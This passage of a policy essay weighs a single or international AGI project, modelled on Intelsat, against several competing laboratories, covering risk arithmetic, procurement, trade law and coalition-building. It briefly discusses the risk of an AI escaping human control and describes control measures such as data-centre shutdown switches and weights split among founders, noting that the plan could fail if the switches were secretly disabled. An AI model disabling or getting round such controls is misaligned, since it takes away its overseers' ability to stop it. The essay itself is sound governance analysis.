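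Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had other customers. A company that built AGI for a single public buyer would find it much harder to say no. Its staff could resign, but there would be no rival laboratory to hire them.

Critics of Forethought's conclusion argue that it understates the danger of having several teams. Each project is another chance to build an AI that escapes human control, and one such system may be enough for a catastrophe. If each project had an independent 10% chance of building one, the risk would be 10% with one project and 41% with five (1 − 0.9⁵). But the risks aren't independent, because laboratories use similar methods and copy one another. If all five would fail for the same reason, five projects are little riskier than one. A single project may also build many models, each with its own chance of going wrong, so reducing the number of teams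 helps only if it also reduces the number of dangerous attempts.

Other critics expect a single project to be much slower because of bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas. Forethought treats this slowness mainly as a threat to the American lead. People who think safety research needs more time could see it as the best argument for centralising, although a badly run project might be both slow and careless.

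The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* also opposes centralisation, arguing that calls for political control accompany every major revolution in communications technology, always in the name of aims such as safety or sharing wealth. This is a useful warning about motives, but it doesn't show whether AGI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

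By January 2026 Forethought had published a more favourable view of one kind of central project, an international one. Its Intelsat plan tentatively calls this the most desirable feasible option, because allied governments could restrain the US government and one another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. That prospect would give several countries a much stronger reason to insist on a share of control before the project succeeded.

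The plan is meant to make that control physical. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them required the consent of two-thirds. This is better than a written promise. Forethought's main complaint about earlier proposals was that they relied on such promises. The plan might still fail if American troops guarded the American data centres and somebody had secretly disabled the shutdown switches.

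The case for one project therefore seems to depend on untested controls. A national project with an ordinary contract would have the disadvantages of concentration without even those controls.

### Why the other teams could carry on

If a coalition paid OpenAI to build AGI under strict limits, Google, Anthropic and xAI would still have their chips, staff and customers. The coalition could outbid these rivals for some researchers and computing power, but they could take on the private customers that OpenAI no longer had time to serve.

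Forethought's 2024 analysis gives a reason to expect more than one team. If AGI would earn more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue equally and both cover their costs. A larger market can therefore support more teams, although high training costs limit their number. Public money could strengthen the effect of market size if it convinced investors that AGI was close.

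A government would need legal powers to stop developers outside the public project. It could ban large training runs outside the project, or require a licence for them, and inspect data centres to enforce the rule. It would probably also need to grant an exemption from competition law before rival companies could merge their research. A DX rating would give the public project first claim on scarce chips, which could slow competitors without banning them. This is also a legal power, because a chipmaker can't refuse a rated order as it could an ordinary contract.

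None of these measures would bind a laboratory in China. Under the Intelsat plan, countries that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. A government that expected AGI within a year might still prefer having its own to getting access on someone else's terms.

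The original Intelsat had a milder version of this problem. Its first agreements ruled out separate regional systems, and it kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. The Soviet Union launched a rival in 1971, but it stayed small. Members then began to build their own systems, and by the 1990s fibre-optic cables had taken much of the business. An AGI project might need only a few years of monopoly if it used them to solve the main safety problems. Forethought hopes for something close to this, since it thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable.

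Purchasing could make such a ban easier to accept, because a company that had to stop its own training might object less if it received a contract to work on the shared project. The law would reduce the number of teams, and the payment would compensate the company for stopping.

### What the partners would have to agree on

A coalition would first need to decide what the AI should value. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a safe model must not help anyone carry out catastrophic plans, such as using a new bioweapon, and the founders could probably agree on that. They would disagree about much else. For example, German law makes Holocaust denial a crime, while American law generally protects it, so the founders would have to decide whether the model should help an American user write a leaflet that would be illegal in Berlin. They could train the base model to refuse a short list of catastrophic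 uses and let each country set any other limits in its own version. This would make agreement easier, but the coalition's ethical limits would be quite narrow.

Governments that pay for a project expect work for their own companies. The European Space Agency formally aims to give each country's industry contracts in proportion to the country's contribution, which keeps members willing to pay but can send work to weaker suppliers. Intelsat had a better compromise, under which members received contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies matched others on price and quality. For frontier AI, that rule would send most of the training work to American companies. Other founding countries might ask for data centres or chip orders in return, and the plan for an AGI project modelled on Intelsat would place half the data centres outside the United States.

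Secrecy would be difficult as well. European researchers might join a project that published its work, but the same publications would help excluded countries catch up. Intelsat members had free access to technical information, yet export controls still made it hard for the organisation to get data from American military satellites. AGI would have far more military uses. The project would probably share its findings with member governments but very little with the public, which would fall short of the transparency Naudé and Dimitri want. Members could at least allow outside auditors with security clearance, though auditors chosen by the project's owners are a weaker check than a competitor or a free press.

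Trade rules are another reason for secrecy. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, the United States, the EU, Japan and other members open many public contracts to one another's companies. A national AGI project that accepted only domestic bidders would probably need the agreement's exemption for purchases indispensable to national security. An international organisation buying under its own rules might fall outside the agreement. EU law has its own security exemption. A government that uses either exemption can choose its partners freely and disclose less, but it has to present the project as a matter of defence. That is hard to reconcile with a promise to develop AGI for everyone's benefit, and it might confirm China's suspicions about the project's purpose.

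Forming a coalition takes time. Intelsat was unusually quick, taking two years to get from the American law that authorised it to the first international agreement. It achieved global coverage in 1969. Its founders moved fast by keeping the group small and postponing their hardest disputes, and a permanent agreement came into force only in 1973. American dominance also helped, because the Europeans had no realistic alternative. Today the United States depends on the Netherlands for the machines that print advanced chips and on Taiwan for most of the chips. Its partners can therefore ask for more, which could make an agreement fairer but slower to reach.

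Even if a coalition formed in two years, as Intelsat did, AI systems would by then be several generations ahead of those it had negotiated about. The companies it wanted to hire might also need its money even less than they do now.
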